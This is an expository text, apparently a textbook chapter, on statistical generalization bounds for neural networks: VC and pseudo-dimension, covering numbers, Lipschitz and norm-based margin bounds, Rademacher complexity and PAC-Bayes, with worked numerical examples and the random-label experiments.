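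Measuring the distance only at the sample inputs can make a finite cover possible. Any two different thresholds on a line differ by a full unit somewhere, so no finite list covers all thresholds on the whole line, but on n points they produce only n + 1 labelings. The derivatives of ReLU networks also jump, so *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) covers them on samples and bounds the size of the cover using their pseudo-dimension.

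If n is below the pseudo-dimension, rounding the output at each training input gives a cover. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this cover has at most 20^n functions. Since ln N then grows in proportion to n, more data does not lower the bound. The finite-class formula gives 1.22 before adding the rounding error, so the bound is again vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

Covering numbers can also give a faster rate. *Deeper or Wider* (2024) quotes an inequality for squared error in which the excess error over the best predictor shrinks roughly like V/n instead of √(V/n). The price is in the constants. With B = 1 and a convenient choice of the free parameters, the failure probability is at most

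14·N·exp(−αn / 2,568),

where α is part of the error allowed. For the running network, with the cover above, this takes about 7.5 trillion examples to guarantee an excess error of 0.1 for a network that fits the training data as well as the best predictor does. The inequality is useful for finding how fast the error falls as n grows, and that remains its main use. *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still goes from pseudo-dimension to covering numbers in this way.

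### More than two classes

A network that classifies digits has ten output units and picks the digit with the highest score. The VC dimension is defined for two labels, so we apply it to the yes-or-no question of whether the network is wrong on a given image and label. The answer depends on comparing the correct digit's score with each of the other nine.

If the network in the running example has ten outputs, W rises to 89,610 and the output layer contributes nine polynomials per training example. The bound on the dimension becomes 3.91 million, 1.2% more than for two classes. With 1,000 classes it would be 6.76 million, 75% more than for two. Only the larger W changes the finite-class bound, because that bound holds for any bounded loss.

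### Signs of a vacuous bound

A bound above 1 is useless, and so is a bound on the error above 1/2 when there are two equally common classes. A bound below 1 can also be meaningless if the dimension V exceeds n. With V = 160,000 and n = 60,000, the formula with ln(en/V) gives 0.32, but the correct value is 1.18. The formula fails because (en/V)^V is not a valid bound on the number of labelings for these values, and its result even falls as V grows beyond n.

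Replacing the labels with coin flips is another check. A bound that depends only on W, L and n stays the same, but a network that still fits the training set now has a gap of about 1/2 between training and test error. A bound that holds for both sets of labels must therefore be at least about 1/2 for the real labels too.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this check standard with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained image classifiers on the real labels, then on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random class, keeping the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings the same. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

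| Network and data | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
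| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The small Inception network has a gap of 14 percentage points on the real labels and 90 on the random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and n has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points even for the real labels.

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise, and faster than they fitted real images with random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a fraction of the labels, the test error rose steadily with that fraction. Regularization (methods meant to prevent overfitting) did not reliably stop the memorization. With dropout and weight decay, Inception v3 still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay.

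Fitting one random labeling of the training set suggests that a network can produce most labelings, because the random one is drawn uniformly from all of them. It does not prove that the network shatters the set. But by Sauer's lemma, a class that produces more than half of the 2^n two-class labelings of n points has VC dimension at least n/2, which is enough to make the VC bound vacuous.

The problem also arises with models other than neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs that can fit any labels, and got a test error of 1.2% without regularization. They republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

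Later work mostly kept the test but disputed how much it rules out. Zhang and colleagues had written that the existing norm-based bounds did not seem to explain their results either. Neyshabur and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared four measures based on weight norms and margins. All four were higher for random labels than for real ones, and the difference grew with the training set. So the test eliminates measures that depend only on the architecture, but not measures of the trained weights. (Whether any uniform bound can succeed is a separate dispute.)

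Yu and colleagues restrict the data instead. They prove that two-layer networks that minimize the training loss reach high accuracy once the width is at least of order W₀ and the number of examples is at least of order W₀², where W₀ is the width needed to represent the true labels with a given confidence. Wider networks do not require more data. Random labels don't satisfy the condition, because no network of any width can represent labels that are independent of the input.

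### Common mistakes in the calculation

The most common mistake is to use the number of parameters as the dimension. For the running network, this suggests that 150 million examples are enough for a gap of 0.1, when the correct figure is 6.5 billion. With a million examples, it gives a bound of 0.78, although the theorem guarantees nothing with so few.

Dropping the logarithm causes a similar error. Setting √(V/n) to 0.1 gives 386 million examples, which is 17 times too few. The dimension bound also contains a logarithm, and leaving it out reduces the bound from 3.86 million to W·L = 266,103.

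Another mistake is to treat an upper bound on the dimension as its value. Yu and colleagues, for instance, describe the VC dimension of ReLU networks as equal to the number of parameters times the depth. This is harmless in an upper bound on the gap, where it can only make the result too large, but it is an error in a lower bound. Petersen and Zech prove that, for some distribution, the largest gap in the class exceeds √(V/(1,280n)) with probability at least 1/64. Setting V = 3.86 million would give 0.22 for 60,000 examples, but the known lower bound of 78,400 on V supports only 0.03.

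## Using a Lipschitz constant: covering the space of weights

If every weight must stay between −B and B, a grid of weight settings gives a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one on the list.

The sine class has infinite VC dimension, but it is easy to cover in this way once w is bounded. Suppose the functions are sin(wx), with x between 0 and 1 and w between −1,000 and 1,000. Changing w by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01, because the slope of the sine is never steeper than 1 and x is at most 1. So if we choose 100,000 values of w spaced 0.02 apart, every function in the class is within 0.01 of a function with one of those values.

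To turn this into a generalization bound, we need a loss that changes no faster than the output does. Classification error doesn't qualify, because it jumps when the score crosses 0. The usual substitute is a ramp loss, which is 1 when the score is on the wrong side of 0, 0 when it is on the right side by at least 1, and a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the classification error. Replacing a function by its neighbor on the list changes the average ramp loss by at most ε on the training data and by at most ε on new data. If the list has N functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class has a gap of at most

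√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)) + 2ε.

For the sine class with 1,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.11.

This approach uses the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. Some other bounds called Lipschitz-based use only the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. Those bounds do not depend on W, but they require vastly more data.

### From a grid on the weights to a list of networks

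A network with W parameters between −B and B corresponds to a point in a W-dimensional box. If we allow each parameter ⌈B/η⌉ evenly spaced values, we get a grid of ⌈B/η⌉^W points, and every point of the box is within η of some grid point in every coordinate.

We then need to know how far the output can move when every weight moves by at most η. Petersen and Zech change the weights one at a time. Let d be the size of the largest layer, counting the input, and let the inputs lie between −1 and 1. In a ReLU network with B at least 1, the signals can grow by a factor of at most 2Bd per layer. A changed weight multiplies one of these signals, and each later layer magnifies the resulting change by at most Bd. After all W changes, the output has moved by at most

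W·(2Bd)^(L−1)·η.

Setting this equal to ε fixes the grid spacing, and the list then satisfies, up to rounding,

ln N ≤ W·[ln(W/ε) + (L − 1)·ln(2Bd) + ln B].

The Lipschitz constant is exponential in depth, but it appears in the bound only through its logarithm, so depth contributes a factor of about L. In the running network, with B = 1, each additional layer can multiply the Lipschitz constant by 1,568, which adds 7.4 to the bracket.

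Petersen and Zech choose ε = 1/√n. For networks with outputs between −1 and 1, and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, their bound on the gap is

4·√((W·ln(W√n) + W(L − 1)·ln(2Bd) + ln(2/δ)) / n) + 2/√n.

The printed theorem omits the term W·ln B. This term matters only when B is above 1, and replacing L − 1 by L more than makes up for the omission. The proof also gives a leading constant of 2 instead of 4.

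For the running network with 60,000 examples and B = 1, the printed formula gives a bound of about 27. With a loss between 0 and 1, the sharper constants of the finite-class formula reduce the bound to 4.84, which is still vacuous. Allowing weights ten times as large would raise it by only about 10%.

### Sigmoidal units cost no more than ReLUs

The grid argument uses only a limit on the slope of the activation function, so the function need not be made of linear or polynomial pieces. Petersen and Zech also require that the activation function be at most a constant times |x|. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies this, but the logistic function doesn't, because it is 1/2 at 0. We can still handle the logistic function directly, since its output never exceeds 1 and its slope never exceeds 1/4.

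In the running network with logistic hidden units and B = 1, changing every weight by η changes each first-layer sum by at most 785η and each first-layer output by at most a quarter of that. Repeating the calculation for the other two layers gives a Lipschitz constant of 493,251. The same layer-by-layer calculation for ReLUs gives 23.6 million, far below the 218 billion from the general formula, which treats every layer as if it had 784 units. The table assumes a ramp loss and ε = 1/√n.

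| Hidden units | Lipschitz constant in the weights | Bits per parameter at n = 60,000 | Bound at n = 60,000 | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, general formula | 218 billion | 45.6 | 4.84 | 158 million |
| ReLU, layer by layer | 23.6 million | 32.4 | 4.08 | 117 million |
| Logistic, layer by layer | 493,251 | 26.8 | 3.72 | 99 million |

Reducing the ReLU constant by a factor of more than 9,000 lowers the bound by only 16%. The third column gives the bits needed to write down one coordinate of a grid point. The layer-by-layer ReLU grid is about as fine as 32-bit storage, so its bound is close to the 4.05 we got by counting 32-bit settings.

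For logistic units, ln N is about 1.65 million. In the bound, it replaces the VC dimension, for which the (WU)² theorem gave 318 trillion. Nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring output changes below ε. Adding a tiny ripple to a sigmoid can make the VC dimension infinite, but it barely affects the cover if the ripple is smaller than ε.

In exchange, the weights must stay in the box, and the bound uses the ramp loss on the training data, which can be high even when the network classifies every training example correctly, if the margins are small. The bound still has a factor of W, the number of parameters, so it is vacuous until n is well above W.

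### The factor L is not an artifact of the grid

A grid may list many networks that compute nearly the same function, so the true covering number could be much smaller. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that it isn't, up to a constant. For ReLU networks with L layers of width at most h (counting the input as a layer), with weights up to B, the logarithm of the covering number is of order

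h²L·log((h + 1)^L·B^L / ε).

A network with all layers of width h has about W = h²L parameters, so this is WL·log(Bh) plus W·log(1/ε), which matches the grid estimate. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and 1/92,160,000 in the lower bound, so the result shows how the covering number grows but is too loose to calculate its value. The lower bound also assumes that h and L are at least 60.

Their lower bound uses zigzag functions of a single input. Half of the layers can produce any very flat zigzag with order h²L corners. Each remaining layer stretches the zigzag vertically by a factor of order Bh, so its height becomes exponential in L. Each corner can then be placed at exponentially many heights that differ by more than ε. The logarithm of the number of such zigzags is the number of corners times a factor of order L·log(Bh).

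These functions have enormous outputs, which would have little effect on a loss between 0 and 1. But another result in the paper implies that the factor L can also appear when outputs stay near the range from −1 to 1. ReLU networks with weights of at most 1 can approximate every function on the interval from 0 to 1 that has Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1, with an error of order 1/(h²L²·log h). Covering all those functions to precision ε takes at least e^(c/ε) functions, for some constant c. At precision 1/(h²L²·log h), the logarithm of the networks' covering number is therefore at least of order h²L²·log h, or L·log h per parameter.

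### Counting fewer weights

The exponent W in the size of the grid is the number of weights that can vary, so sparse networks have smaller covers. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) bounds the covering number N of networks with at most K nonzero weights by a quantity raised to the power K. That quantity includes a factor for the position of each nonzero weight, so the zero weights need not be chosen in advance. For the running network at n = 60,000, each nonzero weight adds about 42 to the bound on ln N. The generalization bound is then 1.76 if one weight in ten is nonzero and 0.56 if one in a hundred is.

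In *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Long and Sedghi (2019) count each shared weight of a convolutional network only once. They also replace the box around zero with a ball around the network's initial weights, because training often moves the weights only a short distance.

Their argument applies to any Lipschitz-parameterized class, meaning one whose functions are the image of a unit ball in W-dimensional space under a map with a finite Lipschitz constant A. Such a class has a cover of at most (3A/ε)^W functions. To build the cover, we choose as many points in the unit ball as possible with every two more than ε/A apart. Every point of the ball is then within ε/A of a chosen point, so every function in the class is within ε of the function at a chosen point. Balls of radius ε/(2A) around the chosen points do not overlap and fit inside a slightly larger ball,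 so comparing volumes limits the number of chosen points.

To find A, let β be the sum over all layers of the spectral norm of the change since initialization. Here a convolution counts as the large matrix that it applies to the whole image. Suppose that each initial layer has spectral norm 1 and each input has Euclidean length at most 1. A layer that has moved by β_i stretches its input by at most 1 + β_i, and the product of these factors is at most e^β. The bound, for β of at least 5, is then a constant times

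√((W·(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The number of pixels does not appear.

The bound still depends on depth. If every layer moves by a fixed amount, β is proportional to L and the WL term returns. If the layers have spectral norm 1 + ν at initialization instead of 1, a term νL is added to β. The bound grows more slowly than those containing a product of spectral norms and a margin, because β does not appear inside an exponential.

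Long and Sedghi do not specify the constant, but we can get a numerical bound by inserting their cover into the finite-class formula. For a convolutional network with 1,000 weights, β = 5, λ = 1 and 60,000 examples, the bound is 0.34. If the network uses each weight at 784 positions and we count every copy separately, the first term becomes 28 times as large and the bound rises to 9.3.

To avoid fixing the distance β before training, Long and Sedghi apply the theorem to a sequence of radii, each twice the last, and give each radius a share of the failure probability δ. The bound then holds for whatever distance training produces, with an extra term of order ln ln β. The same method works for the box size B.

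They also give a version for networks that fit the training data well. In this version, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most a small percentage plus a term that shrinks like W/n instead of √(W/n).

They trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of channels. The gap rose with the product of W and the distance from initialization. As W alone grew, the gap stayed almost flat and the distance tended to fall, which they offer as an explanation for the flat gap that is consistent with their bound. But for β of at least 5, W·β can stay constant only if the distance falls like 1/W. For smaller β, their other bound is of order βλ√(W/n), so a fall like 1/√W is enough. The experiments show that the distance tends to fall as W grows, but they do not establish either rate.

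### When only the dependence on the input is known

The other kind of Lipschitz bound covers a space of functions instead of the space of weights. If the network has Lipschitz constant Λ with respect to its input, it belongs to the class of all functions with that constant, and a cover of this class does not depend on the architecture.

To build the cover, divide the input space into cells so small that no function in the class can change by more than about ε/2 within a cell, and list the rounded value in each. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction*, obtain

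ln N ≤ (4Λ/ε)^d · ln(8/ε)

for outputs between −1 and 1 and an input space of diameter 1, where d is now the dimension of the input space. With Λ = 5 and ε = 0.1, ln N is at most about 175,000 for two inputs. For 784 inputs the limit is above 10^1,804.

Chaining, which combines covers at many precisions, gives a bound on the gap that shrinks like n^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor, when d is above 2. Gottlieb and colleagues state the slightly weaker n^(−1/(d+1)) because they replace the logarithm with a power to simplify an integral. For d = 784, n^(−1/d) is 0.986 at 60,000 examples, and halving it would take 2^784 (about 10^236) times as much data.

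A better proof would not help much. Consider the function

max(0, 1 − Λ·distance to the nearest training input),

which has Lipschitz constant Λ. It is 1 on every training input and 0 on any new input farther than 1/Λ from all of them. Suppose the inputs are images whose 784 pixels are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Two such images are typically about 11.4 apart, and a new one will almost certainly be more than 10 away from all 60,000 training images. With Λ = 0.1, the function therefore averages 1 on the training set and 0 on new data. A constant of 0.1 is already small, since the output can change by at most 2.8 between opposite corners of the input space.

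Real images are less spread out than random noise. Gottlieb and colleagues show that d can be the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they define by how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. If the data lie near a low-dimensional set but not on it, the bound gains a term proportional to their average distance from it. With d = 10, n^(−1/d) is 0.33 at 60,000 examples, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

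Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, use the distances between data points instead. For a network with zero training loss, they bound the squared error on a test set by a squared Lipschitz constant times the average squared distance from each test point to its nearest training point. This distance is measured after applying the first layer's weights and includes the difference between the two points' labels. In their MNIST experiments, the bound agreed with the true test error to within 22% on average.

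When there are no more training examples than input dimensions, one can construct ReLU networks with zero training loss for which the bound does not depend on width or depth. In these networks the first layer does all the fitting and the later layers pass its output on. For 28 by 28 images, this construction works for at most 784 training examples. The bound also requires the test inputs and their labels, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly.

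## Using weight norms and margins

Pseudo-shattering treats an output that exceeds its threshold by a millionth the same as one that exceeds it by 10. Only for this reason does the rippled sigmoid, an activation that differs from the logistic function by an arbitrarily small wiggle, give networks infinite VC dimension. Norm-based bounds instead use the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with each output clearing its threshold by a fixed margin. That number can depend on the size of the weights and not on how many there are.

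From here on, assume that every input has Euclidean length at most 1 and that the networks have no biases.

### Shattering with a margin

A class γ-shatters a set of points if, for some choice of thresholds, one for each point, it can produce every labeling with outputs at least γ above the threshold for label 1 and at least γ below it for label 0. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It is at most the pseudo-dimension, and it never increases as γ grows. The output of the two-unit network with rippled sigmoids and output weights of 1 never exceeds 0.82c in absolute value, where c is the size of the ripple, so its fat-shattering dimension is 0 at any scale above 0.82c.

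The matching quantity on the training set is the margin. With one output, an example's margin is the score if the label is "yes" and minus the score if it is "no". With several classes, it is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Bartlett proved in 1996 that a classifier's error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16 rather than on the VC dimension.

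Ordinary training tends to produce margins. Suppose a network trained on targets of 1 and −1 reaches an average squared error of 0.01. Each example with a margin below 0.5 has a squared error of at least 0.25, so at most 4% of the examples can have such a margin.

### A linear classifier

Take the functions w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most A, and suppose that they γ-shatter m points. Pick any assignment of plus and minus signs to the points. Some weight vector w puts the plus points at least γ above their thresholds and the minus points at least γ below, and another, w′, does the opposite. The outputs of w and w′ therefore differ by at least 2γ at every point, in the direction of its sign. Adding up these differences gives

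(w − w′)·(±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_m) ≥ 2γm.

Since w − w′ has length at most 2A, the signed sum of the points has length at least γm/A, whatever the signs. But if we choose the signs by tossing coins, the average squared length of the sum is at most m, because the cross terms cancel on average. Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most √m, and so

m ≤ (A/γ)².

With A = 10 and γ = 1, the class can γ-shatter at most 100 points, whether the images have 784 pixels or a million. Its VC dimension, by contrast, equals the number of pixels. According to a machine-learning text from LORIA, a French computer science laboratory, the fat-shattering dimension stays finite even when the number of inputs is infinite.

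### Sigmoid networks with small weights

Bartlett proved a similar result for sigmoid networks and published the full version as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). Suppose the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. The fat-shattering dimension of a network with L layers is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

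(cA)^(L(L+1)) / γ^(2L),

where c is a constant. For two layers this is A⁶/γ⁴. Doubling A multiplies it by 64 and halving γ multiplies it by 16, but adding a million hidden units changes nothing. Without a limit on the number of hidden units, the VC dimension of the same class is infinite.

The number of units drops out because of a sampling argument usually credited to Bernard Maurey. A unit's weighted sum is A times a weighted average of its inputs, some with their signs flipped. The argument replaces this weighted average with the plain average of k inputs drawn at random, each with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the mean squared error in the weighted sum is at most A²/k. With A = 10, 400 draws reduce the typical error to 0.5, even if the layer below has a million units. A cover therefore only has to list averages of a few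 hundred units.

### Fitting random signs

Bartlett's general theorem gives loose bounds because it evaluates the dimension at the scale γ/16 and multiplies it by two logarithms. For the linear classifier with A = 10 and γ = 1, the dimension bound at that scale is 160² = 25,600, and the theorem bounds the gap by about 11 for 60,000 examples.

Rademacher complexity gives a tighter bound than VC dimension from nearly the same argument. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we find the largest average of sign times output that any function in the class achieves. The Rademacher complexity is this maximum, averaged over the random signs. It is 0 for a single function, because the signs cancel on average, and 1 for a class that can output every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample. Large networks can memorize random labels, so we must restrict the class to get a useful bound, for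 example by limiting the size of the weights.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every function in the class is at most

(fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·(Rademacher complexity) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the linear classifier, the best weight vector points along the signed sum of the inputs. This sum has an average length of at most √n, so the complexity is at most A/√n. With A = 10, γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 0.10. The VC bound for the same classifier is 0.38 with 784 pixels and vacuous with a million, while the Rademacher bound stays at 0.10.

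### Removing one layer at a time

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) bound the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks in terms of upper limits F₁, …, F_L on the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices. Their proof starts at the output and removes one layer at a time.

The output unit is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer's outputs. As before, its best weights point along the signed sum of those outputs. This takes out the factor F_L and leaves the length of the signed sum, a vector with one entry for each hidden unit.

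Doubling a ReLU unit's weights doubles its output, so each unit contributes to the squared length of the vector the squared length of its own weights times a factor that depends only on their direction. A bound on the Frobenius norm limits the total squared length of all the weights in the layer. The vector is longest when that whole total goes to one unit whose direction makes the factor largest, so a layer of 100 units can't produce a longer vector than a single unit can.

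We are left with the absolute value of one unit's signed sum. The absolute value of z is at most max(0, z) + max(0, −z), and both parts have the same average because the random signs are symmetric, which gives the factor of 2. Once the absolute value is gone, the standard contraction lemma lets us drop the ReLU, because applying a function that never magnifies differences cannot make a class better at fitting random signs. That leaves the signed sum of the outputs of the layer below, and we can repeat the procedure.

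At the input, the complexity is at most

2^L · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had proved a bound of this form in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015).

The factor of 2 is generally unavoidable in this step, but Golowich and colleagues found a way to make it nearly harmless. Let Z be the largest signed sum that the class can achieve. Instead of the average of Z, they bound (1/λ)·ln(average of e^(λZ)), which is never smaller, for a positive number λ. The same steps work inside the exponential, where e^(λ|z|) is at most e^(λz) + e^(−λz). The 2 now multiplies the average of the exponentials instead of the signed sum, so after L layers the logarithm turns 2^L into L·ln 2. Writing F for the product of the norm limits, the result is

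L·ln 2/λ + F√n + λF²n/2.

A small λ makes the first term large and a large λ makes the last term large. With the best λ, and after dividing by n, the complexity is at most

F₁F₂⋯F_L · (√(2L·ln 2) + 1) / √n.

The factor in brackets is 3.0 instead of 8 for three layers, and 4.7 instead of 1,024 for ten layers. The bound still includes the product of the norms.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) applies the argument to blocks of layers and also uses the spectral norms. If each layer's spectral norm is at most half its Frobenius norm, the bracket becomes a constant of about 21 at any depth. This improves the bound only for networks deeper than about 295 layers, where the older bracket exceeds 21.

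### The spectral-norm margin bound

A 100-unit layer that passes on its 100 inputs unchanged has a spectral norm of 1, because it does not magnify its input, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore multiply only the layers' spectral norms together.

Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i. Let b_i be the sum of the lengths of its units' weight vectors, after subtracting a reference matrix chosen before training. With high probability, for every network and every γ, the error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ plus a term of order

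(s₁s₂⋯s_L) · (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n),

where the sum runs over the layers. The full bound also contains logarithms of n and of the largest layer size, and a small term for the failure probability.

The product s₁s₂⋯s_L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. The ratio b_i/s_i measures how many separate directions a layer uses. For a layer with a reference matrix of zero and 100 units whose weight vectors have equal length, the ratio is 100 if the vectors are orthogonal and 10 if they are identical. If only one unit has nonzero weights, the ratio is 1. The ratios are added over the layers, not multiplied.

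The margin γ has to appear together with the norms. Multiplying the output weights by 10 makes every margin ten times as large without changing any classification. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, a bound that divided by γ alone would not be valid, because we could make it as small as we liked by rescaling the network. When the bound also includes the product of spectral norms, that product grows tenfold too, and the two changes cancel. The bound depends on n through the usual 1/√n factor.

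This bound is also Lipschitz-based, and its proof uses a cover, but the cover lists each layer's outputs on the training inputs instead of listing weights. For every entry in the first layer's list, the proof makes a list for the second layer, and so on up to the output. An error in the output of layer i can grow by at most a factor equal to the product of the spectral norms of the layers above it.

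Maurey's sampling argument, applied to a whole weight matrix at once, keeps each list short. The logarithm of a list's length is proportional to b_i² and inversely proportional to the square of the error allowed in that layer. It depends on the number of weights only through a further logarithm, whereas with the grid on the weights the whole expression was multiplied by that number. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the allowed error among the layers so that the complete list is as short as possible.

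Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the formula on AlexNet, a convolutional network, by training it on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones. The margins looked similar in the two cases, but after they divided the margins by the norm terms in the bound, those for random labels were clearly smaller. The weight norms kept growing during training, while the distribution of the normalized margins stabilized. Judged by normalized margins, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

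### Adding noise to the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar bound without covers. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the generalization gap of a classifier with randomly perturbed weights, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far the distribution of the perturbed weights is from a "prior" distribution fixed before training. If a network tolerates a lot of noise in its weights, the perturbations can be large, which makes the divergence smaller.

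Their perturbation lemma says how much noise a ReLU network tolerates. Change the weight matrix of each layer by a matrix with spectral norm u_i, where u_i is at most s_i/L. The output then changes by at most

e · (s₁s₂⋯s_L) · Σ (u_i/s_i).

The proof bounds the change layer by layer, from the bottom up. Each perturbed layer multiplies the change from the layer below by at most s_i(1 + 1/L), then adds a change of its own. Over L layers, the factors of (1 + 1/L) multiply to at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e.

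The noise must not move any output by more than γ/4, so that an example with margin γ keeps its classification. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and center the prior at zero. The KL divergence is then the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². Noise of this size on an h by h matrix has a spectral norm of about σ√h, up to a logarithm, and the lemma says how large σ may be. With the largest allowed σ, the bound on the gap is of order

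(s₁s₂⋯s_L) · L · √(h · Σ (F_i/s_i)²) / (γ√n),

up to logarithms, where F_i is now the actual Frobenius norm of layer i. The factor √h appears because every weight receives noise, including those that matter little.

Up to logarithms, this bound is never better than the one that uses b_i, because the sum of the lengths of h weight vectors is at most √h times the Frobenius norm of their matrix, and the two ways of summing over layers differ by at most a factor of L, which this bound includes. The main advantage of the noise argument is that it is shorter and easier to modify.

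### Evaluating a bound on a trained network

The first step is to choose the reference matrices, which must not depend on the training data. Zero is the usual choice for a plain network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The random initial weights are another option.

We can then measure the norms and the margins. The theorems leave out biases, but a bias is a weight on an extra unit that always outputs 1. Adding such a unit to each layer includes the biases, though it makes the norms slightly larger and the input vectors longer.

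This example uses a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output, trained on 60,000 images. The norms and margins are invented.

| Layer | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Sum of the lengths of the weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Output | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The three norms of the output layer are equal because it has only one weight vector. The product of the Frobenius norms is 15, and the bracketed factor for two layers is 2.67, so the Rademacher complexity is at most 15 × 2.67/√60,000 = 0.163. The next table shows how the error bound depends on γ when δ = 0.05.

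| γ | Training examples with margin below γ (invented) | Complexity term | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The best choice is γ = 2. The VC bound for this network is vacuous, since it has 78,500 weights.

However, the theorem requires us to fix γ and the norm limits before seeing the data, and here we chose them afterwards. As Golowich and colleagues note, we can correct for this by again dividing the failure probability δ among a list of possible values. Suppose the list pairs each of the four values of γ with 73 limits on the product of the Frobenius norms, for 292 combinations. Each limit is 10% above the last, which covers products up to about 1,000. (For ReLU networks only the product matters, because we can move a factor from one layer to another without changing the function.)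 The limit just above 15 is 15.9, and dividing δ by 292 adds 0.01 to the last term, so the bound rises from 0.28 to 0.30.

The other two bounds are much less useful numerically. The table compares the complexity terms for γ = 2. The second column leaves out constants and logarithms, and the third uses the explicit values from the proofs.

| Bound | Without constants and logarithms | With them |
|---|---|---|
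| Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Spectral norms, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 0.30 | about 860 |
| Noise on the weights, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | 1.8 | about 650 |

For the spectral-norm bound, the product of the spectral norms is 6, and the layer ratios of 20 and 1 combine to 24.2. Dividing 6 × 24.2 by 2√60,000 gives 0.30. The explicit version multiplies this by 36·ln(2 × 784)·ln(60,000), or about 2,900. The published constant is 72, but a network with a single output needs only half that. A spectral-norm bound of 0.30 "up to constants and logarithms" therefore does not guarantee an error below 30%. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use their formula to compare datasets and stages of training, where the constants cancel.

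## Comparing the bounds when the network is made wider

Apart from constants and logarithms, most of the bounds so far have the form √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class. In a dimension-based bound C is the VC dimension, and in a norm-based bound it depends on the weight norms and the margin γ. The data needed for a given generalization gap grows in proportion to C, so we can compare the bounds by how C changes when the number of units per hidden layer, h, grows and the number of layers stays the same.

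### How the formulas grow

For ReLU networks of fixed depth, the VC dimension grows like W, up to a logarithm. With h units in each hidden layer, the running network has

W = h² + 787h + 1

parameters. The h² comes from the connections between the two hidden layers, and most of the 787h from the connections to the pixels. Doubling h from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies W by 3.85, compared with 2.23 for the earlier step from 100 to 200. A network with a single hidden layer has 786h + 1 parameters, so its dimension grows only in proportion to h.

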